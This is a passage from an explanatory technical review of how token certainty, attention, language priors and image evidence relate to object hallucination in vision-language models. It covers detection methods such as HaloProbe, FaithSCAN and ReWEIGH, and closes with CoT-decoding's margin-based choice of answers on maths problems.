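Position predicts hallucination partly because of the order in which VLMs describe a scene. Chen and colleagues suggest that models name large, obvious objects first and small, harder-to-recognise ones later. Models may also add objects that usually appear alongside those they have already named.

To change the usual order, the researchers asked for captions that mentioned the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see things first. LLaVA-1.5 13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions. Under this prompt, position predicted hallucination no better than the certainty scores did, and SVAR's performance fell almost to chance.

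A score can seem to predict hallucination just because it changes with position. Zohrabi and colleagues found a clear case of this, an example of Simpson's paradox, in captions by LLaVA-1.5 7B. At most individual positions, attention to the image was at least as high at hallucinated objects as at correct ones. Averaged over whole captions, however, it was higher at correct objects, which made low attention look like a sign of hallucination. The average differed because attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, and correct objects tend to appear earlier.

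Repetition had a similar effect. Captions mention correct objects several times more often than hallucinated ones, and attention to the image is higher at an object's first mention than at later ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

They showed this for attention, not for token probabilities, but the same could happen with certainty. Suppose correct words have an average certainty of 0.90 early in a caption and 0.60 late in it, while hallucinated words average 0.92 early and 0.62 late. If 80% of the correct words come early and 80% of the hallucinated words come late, the overall averages are 0.84 for correct words and 0.68 for hallucinated ones. Low certainty would then look like a good predictor of hallucination, even though hallucinated words were slightly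 more certain at both positions.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that an object's position in the caption does not explain the link between certainty and hallucination. They took objects from the fifth sentence or later, deleted all the preceding sentences and recomputed every score. This removed information and also moved the objects towards the start of the caption. In a second run, they removed the information but kept the objects in roughly the same position by replacing the preceding sentences with generic ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced."

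For LLaVA-1.5 13B, deleting earlier text shifted objects' SVAR scores strongly toward the range that indicates no hallucination, and position accounted for about 93% of that shift. The certainty scores either hardly changed or moved in the opposite direction, probably because earlier text makes a word easier to predict. Hallucinated objects tend to come later, so this effect alone would raise their certainty. Their lower certainty must therefore have another cause, which can't be repetition because the study scored only first mentions.

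Zohrabi and colleagues' own detector, HaloProbe, takes both confounders into account. It trains one network on data in which position and repetition carry no information about whether an object is real, so the network has to learn from attention and certainty. A second network estimates the probability that an object is correct from position and repetition alone. If f is the first network's estimate and g the second's, the combined probability that the object is correct is

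P(correct) = f g / (f g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

For example, if f is 0.6 and g is 0.9, the result is 0.93. HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 0.935 on captions by LLaVA-1.5 7B. Only 3 of the 4,102 inputs to its first network are measures of certainty.

Zohrabi and colleagues also used HaloProbe to correct captions, and tested it with parts left out. On average, 19.4% of captions contained at least one hallucination with the full method, compared with 22.0% without the detailed attention features and 36.1% without position and repetition.

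### What happens when the image is blank

A hallucination can come from a misread image or from text that makes a false object seem likely. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues replaced each photo with a plain grey image, kept the caption the same and checked whether the hallucinated object was still the model's most likely next token at that point in the caption. If it was, they classed the hallucination as language-based, since the model would have written it without seeing the photo. They classed the others as image-sensitive.

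The certainty scores did worse than the internal scores on language-based hallucinations. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, all five internal scores beat both certainty scores by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On image-sensitive hallucinations, the certainty scores matched the best internal score and beat some others by up to 0.11. For Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, they beat all five internal scores.

If a caption has already described a dining table and plates, the text alone can make "fork" very likely. The model may then write the word with high certainty even if the photo shows no fork, and a check for low certainty would miss the error. When the visual evidence is ambiguous, several objects may be plausible as the next token, which raises entropy.

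The classification probably exaggerates the contrast. If an object remains the most likely token without the photo, the text strongly predicts it, so its probability is likely to be high with the photo too. The image-sensitive group is also imprecise, because a blank image is unlike an ordinary photo and may change the next token for reasons unrelated to how the model processed the original.

A second experiment tested whether each score depends on the image. Chen and colleagues kept the original captions and labels but recomputed the scores with the grey image in place of the photo. A score that relies on the image should do no better than chance in this test, while one that relies on patterns in the text should still do better than chance.

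Both certainty scores fell to chance or below. SVAR and another attention score hardly changed for the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so their ability to detect hallucinations had depended little on the image. Results for the attention scores were mixed on newer models, and SVAR got worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4.

Certainty's ability to pick out hallucinated objects therefore comes from the photo and is not just a by-product of how captions are worded. The drop below chance also fits with language priors. When only the text is available, hallucinated objects can be easier to predict than correct ones and so receive higher certainty. Even with the image, however, some hallucinations are among the most certain tokens in a caption.

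### Combining certainty with other signals

A weak score can still be useful if it catches errors that stronger ones miss. Chen and colleagues tested this by combining scores with logistic regression, a simple method that learns a weight for each input. They trained it on 5,000 images and tested it on another 5,000, adding the scores in stages. The results for LLaVA-1.5 13B were:

| Scores included | AUPRC |
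|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + two scores based on attention | 0.53 |
| + two scores that compare the word's internal representation with the image's | 0.61 |
| + a score for how well image representations alone predict the word | 0.66 |
| + token probability and entropy | 0.71 |

The final step shows that certainty contains information about hallucination that position and the five internal scores lack. Measuring certainty takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities. The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone.

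Certainty helped much less outside the LLaVA family. For Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, the attention scores added more to position than they did for LLaVA, and certainty added less. For Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, certainty added little once the attention and similarity scores were included.

### Questions about images

Certainty predicted hallucination even less well when *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on answers to questions, using three VLMs and three datasets. Two of the datasets, HalLoc-VQA and VQA v2, contain questions about objects, their attributes and their relations. The third, HaloQuest, includes questions with false premises, such as asking the colour of a girl's earrings when she isn't wearing any.

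Tong and colleagues used a larger VLM to compare each answer with the image and a reference answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted either or added something the image couldn't confirm. These labels agreed with human judgements on at least 95% of a sample from each dataset.

The table gives AUROCs for the two certainty scores and for FaithSCAN, a small network that Tong and colleagues trained to detect hallucinations. FaithSCAN uses token probability and entropy together with the VLM's internal representations of the answer and the image.

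| Model | Dataset | Token probability | Entropy | FaithSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | HalLoc-VQA | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.754 |
| InstructBLIP | HaloQuest | 0.571 | 0.578 | 0.713 |
| InstructBLIP | VQA v2 | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | HalLoc-VQA | 0.607 | 0.605 | 0.779 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | HaloQuest | 0.447 | 0.440 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | VQA v2 | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.685 |
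| Qwen3-VL 8B | HalLoc-VQA | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | HaloQuest | 0.542 | 0.573 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | VQA v2 | 0.524 | 0.549 | 0.695 |

Entropy averages 0.57 across the nine pairs, compared with 0.72 on captions. For LLaVA-NeXT on HaloQuest, entropy did worse than guessing, meaning hallucinated answers tended to look more certain than faithful ones. A model that accepts a question's false premise can give a fluent, ordinary answer, while a faithful reply has to reject the question.

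The format of the answers may also be to blame. The VLMs often replied in full sentences and added details nobody had asked for, so the scores covered many tokens that weren't part of the answer. When asked whether there was a bowl in the image, for example, one VLM also described the bowl's material and location. Welch and colleagues had better results when they scored only the answer's tokens.

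P(True), which asks the VLM whether its answer was correct, worked better in the same tests, with a mean AUROC of 0.67.

FaithSCAN's advantage depends heavily on its training data. For the results in the table, it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When Tong and colleagues trained it on one of the three datasets and tested it on the other two, its AUROC averaged 0.58, about the same as that of entropy, which needs no training. Although raw certainty is a weak detector, these results don't show that a better general-purpose one is available.

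Tong and colleagues also compared FaithSCAN's inputs and found that the VLM's internal representations of the answer's tokens were the most informative, followed by entropy, while token probability added little. In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, Azachi and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier on next-token probabilities (NTPs) instead of using a fixed formula.

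Yes/no questions remove the influence of position almost entirely, because the answer usually comes first. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on POPE questions answered by LLaVA-1.5 7B. MetaToken, a classifier that uses entropy and token probability along with attention and other features, had an AUROC of 0.73, close to the best result of 0.75. A detector based on SVAR scored 0.37, although it had scored 0.75 on the same model's captions.

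MetaToken's result can't be attributed to certainty alone, and the method would be hard to use in practice. Only 217 of the 3,556 answers were hallucinations, and MetaToken's F1 score for detecting them was 0.22. F1 lies between precision and recall, so either at most 22% of its warnings were correct or it caught at most 22% of the hallucinations.

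## Why a model can be certain of what the image does not show

Low certainty is a weak sign of hallucination partly because many hallucinations come with high certainty. To treat a certain answer as grounded, meaning that it depends on the image and the image supports it, one has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The model gives its answer a high probability.
2. A high probability means that the model has strong evidence for the answer.
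3. The question is about the image, so the evidence comes from the image.
4. The model has read the image correctly.
5. Therefore, the image supports the answer.

A certainty score measures only the probability the model assigns to its answer. When a high score is taken to mean that the image supports the answer, the assumption most likely to fail is that the model's evidence came from the image, because the model can also draw on the question, the words it has already written and what it learned in training.

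### Prior plus evidence

The language prior is the probability the model would give an answer from the text alone. The log-probability of any token is the prior plus the change the image makes:

log p(token | image, text) = log p(token | text) + change due to the image

Here "text" means the question and the words written so far. The equation is true by definition, because the change is the difference between the two log-probabilities. *VLIS* (2023), a method for generating text about images, calls this difference by its standard name, pointwise mutual information (PMI). A negative PMI means the image made the token less likely.

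For yes/no questions, odds are easier to work with. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, apply Bayes' rule, which gives

odds with the image = odds from the text alone × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image would be if the right answer were "yes" than if it were "no".

Suppose a photo shows a dinner table with no fork, and the question is "Is there a fork in the image?" Dinner tables usually have forks, so from the text alone the model would give "yes" a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The evidence in the image divides those odds by 3, which leaves 3 to 1, so the model still answers "yes" with a probability of 0.75. If the text had favored neither answer, the same image would have lowered the probability of "yes" to 0.25.

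The table compares this case with three others.

| Case | Odds of "yes" from text | Image evidence | P("yes") | PMI of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork expected but absent | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 against | 0.75 | −0.18 |
| Fork unexpected but present | 1 to 3 | 9 to 1 for | 0.75 | +1.10 |
| Fork expected and present | 9 to 1 | 11 to 1 for | 0.99 | +0.10 |
| Another utensil misread as a fork | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 for | 0.90 | +0.59 |

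In the first two cases, the model assigns the same probabilities, although one answer is a hallucination and the other is well grounded. Top-token probability, margin and entropy are therefore also the same, and no other formula applied to those probabilities could distinguish the two answers.

Researchers can't observe the prior directly, so they estimate it by removing the image or replacing it with a blank one. Shin (2026) cautions in *BTS* that a model's output without an image is only a proxy for its average output over all possible images. In captions, the prior also changes from word to word. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) found that the image influences the next token less as the caption gets longer. This fits the blank-image tests by Chen and colleagues, in which some hallucinated objects remained the most likely next word without the photo.

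### Do models weigh evidence this way?

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested the additive account on eleven open VLMs, using pictures that defy expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each model, it kept only the cases where the model gave the expected answer without the image. When shown the image, the models gave the answer the picture supported in 64% to 82% of these cases and followed their prior in the rest.

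They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and used the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior to predict whether the model's answer would follow the image rather than the prior. Both mattered for ten of the eleven models, and their effects were additive in log-odds, with no detectable interaction. In seven fits where they applied the blur at the model's own input size, the strongest blur lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also followed the image more often when it was clearer.

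The fork arithmetic predicts the direction of each effect well, but it predicts particular answers poorly. The two quantities explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases left out of the fit, and they predicted individual decisions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.71. One likely reason is that the clarity measure covers the whole picture, while most of the evidence is in the object that defies expectations. Blurring that object alone shifted the models' preference much more than altering an equal area elsewhere.

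A model can answer from the text even if it is biased towards visual evidence. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) reports this for prompts whose text contradicts the image. Its two-parameter model of the decision separates the strength of each source of evidence from the bias towards it. Strong text can outweigh a weak image despite a bias towards the image.

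### How often certain answers are wrong

In *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) recorded the model's certainty at the start of each object mention in its captions, then counted the hallucinations among the most certain quarter of mentions. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, 52 of 373 such mentions were hallucinated, or 13.9% (95% interval 10.3% to 17.7%). For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 20 of 274 were, or 7.3% (4.4% to 10.7%).

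In the paper's main caption test, the two models hallucinated 15.6% and 9.6% of all object mentions. Both rates fall within the intervals for the hallucination rate among the most certain quarter of mentions. If the captions are comparable, high certainty was a weak sign that an object was really there, weaker than the AUROCs in Chen and colleagues' larger study would suggest. Gaps in the annotations could partly explain this by making correct, certain words count as hallucinations. The most certain quarter is also defined by ranking each model's own mentions, so the counts don't show how many hallucinations had a certainty above, say, 95%.

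*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looks for such errors in answers to questions. It takes the 20% of a model's answers that depend least on the image and identifies those that are wrong but have above-median certainty. A filter based on certainty alone would miss these errors.

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it has good evidence for the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed this for text-only models in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with random sampling. They then put a short preamble before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the cases in which the greedy answer became wrong.

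They measured certainty by the first answer token's probability, by the margin and by semantic entropy, and for each measure chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations fell on the certain side of the threshold. About a fifth of the hallucinations by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of those by the instruction-tuned version had one of at least 0.9.

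Any imperfect score leaves some errors above its threshold, so these percentages alone are not surprising. The better evidence is that high-certainty errors recurred on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues compared two preambles and divided the number of questions with high-certainty hallucinations under both by the number with them under either. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, this overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen hallucinations. The models were small and open, and one preamble contained deliberate spelling mistakes. Still, changing the surrounding text was enough to produce high-certainty errors on questions the models could answer.

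### Answers to questions about missing images

If the prior can outweigh the image, a model should be able to answer many visual questions without seeing an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images in 20 categories but left out the images. The models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind used in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

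They also gave four of the models six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that scored 80% with images would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random. But guessing does not explain all of the retained accuracy. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

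GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt acknowledged that there was no image and asked it to guess. The prior therefore depends on how the image is removed, so comparing a model with and without the image can give different results for different prompts.

*Mirage* judged certainty by the wording of replies, not by token probabilities, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Its results mainly show that a fluent, correct answer need not come from the image. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) likewise points out that a model can be highly confident in a correct answer that comes entirely from the language prior. Such an answer is not a hallucination, because the image happens to support it, but the model might give the same answer for an image that shows something else.

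### Comparing probabilities with and without the image

An obvious remedy is to measure the prior and account for it. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, had Qwen2.5-VL 7B describe 500 photos. At every position in each caption, they recorded the model's highest score for any object in the photo and its highest score for any absent object. They then repeated the measurement with the same captions but without the images.

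The table shows how much higher the real objects scored. The paper calls the scores probabilities, but their size suggests they are logits, since object names could hardly average a 24% probability across every word of a caption.

| Position in the caption | With image | Without image | Shift due to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | +4.25 | −0.83 | 5.08 |
| All positions in captions with a hallucination | +2.68 | −2.15 | 4.83 |
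| Positions where the model wrote an absent object | −4.44 | −4.97 | 0.53 |

Without the image, absent objects scored higher on average than real ones, reversing the order seen with the image. Group size may explain part of this reversal, because a photo usually contains only a few of the 80 kinds of object, which gives the absent group many more chances to produce a high score. The change in scores when the image is removed is more informative than the order, because the groups are the same with and without the image.

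The last row covers 190 positions that Cho and Kim selected because the model wrote an absent object there, so the absent object is necessarily ahead with the image. But it was ahead by almost as much without the image, and adding the image shifted the scores by only about a tenth of the usual amount. The text had mostly determined the choice at these positions, though the image still had some effect. A real object was among the 50 most likely tokens in 63.2% of cases.

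Shin tested whether PMI can flag wrong answers. On POPE's yes/no questions, the PMI of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answer had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81. A more complex score, which combined the answer's probability without the image and the similarity of the two distributions, reached 0.71 to 0.77.

PMI can understate the image's support for objects the model already expects. If "fork" has a probability of 0.9 without the image, the image can raise its log-probability by at most 0.11, even when the fork is plainly visible. Comparing the odds avoids this limit, since they rise from 9:1 to 99:1 in the table's third case. A token can also depend little on the image and still be harmless. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* gives the example of "butter" after "peanut", which a model can predict without the image.

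The same comparison can change the answer instead of just flagging it. Contrastive decoding subtracts some of the scores obtained without the image from those obtained with it. With a strength of α, this gives

new log-odds = (1 + α) × log-odds with image − α × log-odds without image = prior + (1 + α) × image evidence

The method therefore gives the image's evidence more weight but keeps the prior. In the fork example, the prior is 2.20 and the evidence is −1.10, so the new log-odds are 1.10 × (1 − α). The answer changes to "no" when α is greater than 1.

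The gains are small. LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions was 83.6% without contrast, 84.5% with contrast against no image, and 80.7% with contrast against a noisy image. In long captions, neither version reduced hallucination, and removing the image significantly increased the share of hallucinated objects.

One reason is a safeguard against absurd outputs, which allows another token to replace the top one only if its original probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is a tenth, no other token qualifies once the top token's probability exceeds about 91%, so the most certain hallucinations cannot be corrected, even when the image strongly contradicts them.

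*Grounded or Guessing?* trains a small network to estimate confidence from a VLM's internal representations, using each question once with its image and once with the image blacked out. This gives the network examples of answers driven by the image and answers driven by the prior.

### Measuring the image's support separately

Jeong and colleagues' method, ReWEIGH, tries to measure how strongly the image supports each word without running the model a second time. It works on the visual tokens, in five steps:

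1. Take the internal representation of each visual token at a late layer and apply the model's output step to it. This gives a score for every word in the vocabulary at every position in the image.
2. At each position, rank the vocabulary by score. If "fork" ranks first, it gets 1, if it ranks tenth, it gets 1/10, and so on.
3. Average these values over all positions to get the word's visual evidence, E.
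4. Subtract E from the word's usual level of evidence, b. This is the median from 500 unlabelled photos, using only the moments when the word was a plausible next token.
5. Divide the shortfall by a typical evidence level, b₀, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and multiply by a maximum penalty, β. Subtract this from the word's logit.

The penalty is β × clip((b − E) / b₀, 0, 1), where b is a word's usual level of evidence, E is its evidence in the current photo and b₀ is the typical level. Suppose b is 0.006 for "fork", E is 0.004 and b₀ is 0.00325. The shortfall is 0.62 of the typical level, so with the β of 1.1 used for LLaVA-1.5, the logit of "fork" falls by 0.68. If "fork" was three times as probable as the only other candidate, its probability falls from 0.75 to 0.60. Words with at least their usual level of evidence keep their original logits.

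Using ranks makes positions easier to compare, because probabilities vary widely between them. In LLaVA-1.5, the probability of the tenth-ranked word was 13.8 times higher at the 90th percentile of positions than at the 10th, so an average of probabilities would mostly reflect a few positions. The separate baseline for each word also matters, because some words rank high in almost any photo. When Jeong and colleagues used a single baseline for all words instead, 58.4% of captions contained a hallucination, compared with 44.8% for the full method and 52.6% without any intervention.

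ReWEIGH reduced the share of hallucinated object mentions from 15.6% to 12.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 9.6% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, while adding only 1.3% to the time per token. Most of the benefit came from using evidence from the photo being captioned. When the evidence came from a different photo, LLaVA-1.5 improved less than half as much, and 50.2% of its captions contained a hallucination.

The evidence score also provides information that certainty does not. Among LLaVA-1.5's most certain mentions, the hallucinated ones had a median shortfall of 1.18 times the typical level, while the correct ones had none. For Qwen2.5-VL, the difference was only 0.10, with an interval that reached zero.

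The rank-based evidence is a modest detector on its own, with an AUROC of 0.68 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-VL. A version based on probabilities flagged errors better, with 0.72 and 0.63, but as in other cases, the better detector was worse for choosing what to write. When Jeong and colleagues used each version to steer LLaVA-1.5's captions, with penalties of the same average size, 44.8% of captions contained a hallucination with ranks and 50.0% with probabilities.

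The penalty's upper limit restricts what ReWEIGH can correct. A penalty of 1.1 can overturn a lead of at most 3 to 1, so a hallucinated word with probability 0.9 stays the most likely. The method can still prevent such a word by changing an earlier one, so that the caption continues differently. Removing the limit caused severe repetition. ReWEIGH also hardly affects yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on those in AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, stayed at 71.96%, probably because the visual evidence for the word "yes" has little to do with whether the image contains, say, a fork.

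### Training certainty to follow perception

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged, but Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, retrain it so that its certainty falls when less of the image is visible. They first added increasing noise to the parts of images that mattered for the question, and found that accuracy fell sharply while certainty barely changed.

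Their certainty score C averages −log p over the k most likely tokens at each step, then averages over the whole output. It rises as the distribution sharpens, because the less likely tokens get very small probabilities. With a k of 2, an even split scores 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 1.20. The reward for certainty during training is

α tanh(β(C − C′)) + (2R − 1) × C_norm

C′ is the certainty with a noisy copy of the image, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C_norm is rescaled C. The first term rewards the model for being more certain with the clear image than with the noisy one. The second term rewards certainty in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Separate rewards cover accuracy and format.

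The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL 7B's certainty changed when Du and colleagues altered the images in a visual maths test. For scale, the certainty scores in the paper's examples are about 15 to 17.

| Change to the image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 |
| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 |

Certainty became much more sensitive to the image but only slightly better at identifying errors. On the original images, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59, and the calibration error fell from 64.6% to 62.2%. Errors are hard to identify on this test because many wrong answers to maths questions come from faulty reasoning. The score also covers the written reasoning, which can inflate certainty.

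A more basic limit is that the first term teaches the model to be less certain when an image is degraded, but the photo of the dinner table without a fork is clear. Only the penalty for certain wrong answers could teach the model to doubt "yes" for that photo, and that penalty depends on having similar cases in the training data.

Training a model to state its confidence in words has not solved the problem either. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-VL 8B wrote an analysis of the image and then rated its confidence in what it saw. In about 64% to 73% of cases, varying parts of the model's written output hardly changed the distribution of ratings. After training meant to improve calibration, this share rose to 70% to 79%, so the ratings depended even less on the analysis.

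### When the model misreads the image

All these methods treat the evidence extracted from the image as a guide to what is there, but in the fourth row of the fork table that evidence is wrong. The probability of "yes" is 0.50 from the text alone and 0.90 with the image. The PMI is therefore positive, and a comparison with the blank image supports the hallucination. ReWEIGH would detect no shortfall if the visual tokens themselves ranked "fork" highly.

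An example from Jeong and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell the causes apart. LLaVA-1.5 described a pizza on a table with a fork nearby, but the utensil in the photo was a pizza server. The model may have added a fork because forks often appear with meals, or it may have misidentified the server as a fork. ReWEIGH's caption left the fork out, so the image evidence may have been good enough.

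The vision encoder can cause such errors by losing or distorting details before the language model receives them. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) tested this by swapping LLaVA-1.5 7B's encoder. Average accuracy on POPE was 82.2% with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one. This shows that visual quality affects hallucination, but it does not measure how many hallucinations begin in the encoder. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) attributed about 16% of 200 hallucinations to poor perception, 20% to drift in later reasoning and 10% to both. More than half remained unexplained. The paper uses "perception" to refer to the language model layers that process the image, not to the encoder.

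Zhang and colleagues studied errors about an object's properties, such as calling a denim jacket leather. They asked three VLMs 3,597 yes/no questions whose correct answer was "no", once with the photo and once with a grey image. The log-odds with the grey image barely predicted which answers would be wrong (correlations of 0.07 to 0.18).

The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 for what it calls the visual signal. But that signal is the log-odds of the final answer, which still includes the prior, and the model answers "yes" exactly when it is positive. Most of the strong correlation therefore follows from how the signal is defined, so the real finding is the weak result for the prior.

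Subtracting a calibrated part of the prior reduced wrong "yes" answers about colour by 11 to 17 percentage points, partly by making the models answer "no" more often. It did not reduce wrong "yes" answers about material on two of the three models. Qwen2.5-VL 3B wrongly answered "yes" to 44.4% of questions about rubber and 41.9% of those about paper, even though its prior for these words did not favour "yes". The correction therefore had no excess prior to subtract and could not turn "yes" into "no".

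Some apparent misreadings were not real errors. The error rate for steel fell from 45.5% to 4.5% after Zhang and colleagues excluded objects that were visibly metallic but labelled as not steel. The same check did not change the error rates for rubber, paper and leather.

The errors may have started after the encoder. For the difficult materials, the signal that separated "yes" from "no" was strong in the middle layers of Qwen's language model but collapsed in the last few. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of six problem words. The add-ons lowered the average rate of wrong "yes" answers for those words from 38.1% to 23.9%.

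## Branching at the first token and choosing the most certain answer

Certainty can also help choose between several answers to the same question. One well-known method is CoT-decoding, which Wang and Zhou introduced in 2024 for text-only models. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers have since applied the idea to images, but maths problems are a simpler way to show how it works and where it fails.

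### The method step by step

Wang and Zhou worked mainly with pre-trained models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training in following instructions. Given a bare question, such a model tends to answer at once, without reasoning. If its reply starts with a less likely token, however, the same model often works the problem out. CoT-decoding searches for those replies:

1. Take the k most likely first tokens of the reply. Wang and Zhou usually set k to 10.
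2. Continue from each one with greedy decoding. This gives k paths, the first of which is the ordinary greedy output.
3. Find the answer in each path, for example by taking the last number.
4. Average the margin (the gap between the two most likely tokens) over the answer's tokens.
5. Keep the path with the highest average, or add up the averages of all paths that give the same answer and keep the answer with the highest total.

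The method needs about k times the computation of a single greedy answer. It also needs a filter, because a useless output can have a high margin. When Wang and Zhou asked Mistral 7B how many apples two people had in total, one path repeated the question with a margin of 0.722, while the direct answer "5", which was wrong, had a margin of 0.227. Wang and Zhou therefore discard outputs that are empty, reach the length limit or end in a question mark.

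Van Niekerk and colleagues use the same procedure to rank paths for further training of a model.

### The glasses problem

Wang and Zhou's main example comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. How much do 16 glasses cost? Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. The paper prints five of the ten paths from PaLM-2 Large, a Google model:

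| Rank of first token | Output | Answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | the amount alone | 60 | 0.029 |
| 2 | the amount alone | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | one sentence | 60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | one sentence | 60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | a worked solution | 64 | 0.994 |

Only the last path contains any reasoning. It multiplies 16 by 5 to get 80, then subtracts the discount of 16 on half the glasses.

Four ways of combining these paths give the following scores:

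| Rule | Score of 60 | Score of 64 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 paths | 1 path | 60 |
| Highest margin | 0.058 | 0.994 | 64 |
| Sum of margins | 0.177 | 0.994 | 64 |
| Mean margin | 0.044 | 0.994 | 64 |

In this example, majority voting picks the wrong answer, and the three rules that use the margin pick the right one. The gap in certainty is too large for the example to show which of the three is best.

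### What each rule rewards

In a closer contest, the rules can all disagree. Suppose ten paths give four different answers:

| Answer | Margins | Paths | Highest | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | **4** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| four | 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 | 3 | 0.80 | **1.80** | 0.60 |
| five | 0.95, 0.45 | 2 | **0.95** | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| six | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |

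Majority voting does not use certainty. The highest-margin rule uses only one path, so a single overconfident path can decide the result, and adding paths gives more chances for one to appear. With the mean, an extra path supporting an answer can make that answer lose. Without its second path, "five" would have a mean of 0.95 and would beat "six".

The sum equals the number of paths times their mean margin, so it depends on both agreement and certainty. A total of 1.80 could come from two paths at 0.90 or nine at 0.20. In the glasses problem, the answer 60 would need 23 paths at its actual average margin to exceed the total for 64, but its four paths would be enough if each had a margin of 0.25, for a total of 1.00.

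The number of paths also depends partly on wording. Three replies to the glasses problem could start differently, with "$", "60" and the customer's name, but give the same unreasoned guess, and the sum would count that guess three times.

Wang and Zhou chose the sum to make the result less sensitive to small differences in the model's scores. They illustrate it with a problem about selling duck eggs, where the right answer, 18, has four paths and a total of 3.49. The runner-up, 20, has a single path at 0.561. All four rules would choose 18 here, so the better evidence for the sum is its accuracy over the full GSM8K test set, in percent:

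| Method | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, told to reason | PaLM-2 Large | PaLM-2 Large, told to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy path | 9.9 | 17.5 | 34.8 | 75.1 |
| Majority vote, 10 random samples | 12.9 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 85.3 |
| Highest margin, 10 branches | 25.1 | 40.2 | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| Summed margins, 10 branches | 25.3 | 48.4 | 64.1 | 87.0 |

Without an instruction to reason, the sum and the highest margin perform almost equally. With such an instruction, the sum is more than eight points ahead for both models, probably because several paths then reach the right answer and agreement between them becomes informative. The sum's lead over majority voting on PaLM-2 is smaller, at 1.7 points, and the two methods differ in how they generate paths as well as in how they combine them.

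The sum also did better in GCoT-decoding, a related method by Luo and colleagues that groups answers by meaning before adding up their scores. With Gemma 7B on GSM8K, choosing the single most certain path gave the right answer 15.3% of the time, while choosing the group with the highest total did so 21.8% of the time. However, their score combines the margin with a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning.

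### Results on pre-trained models

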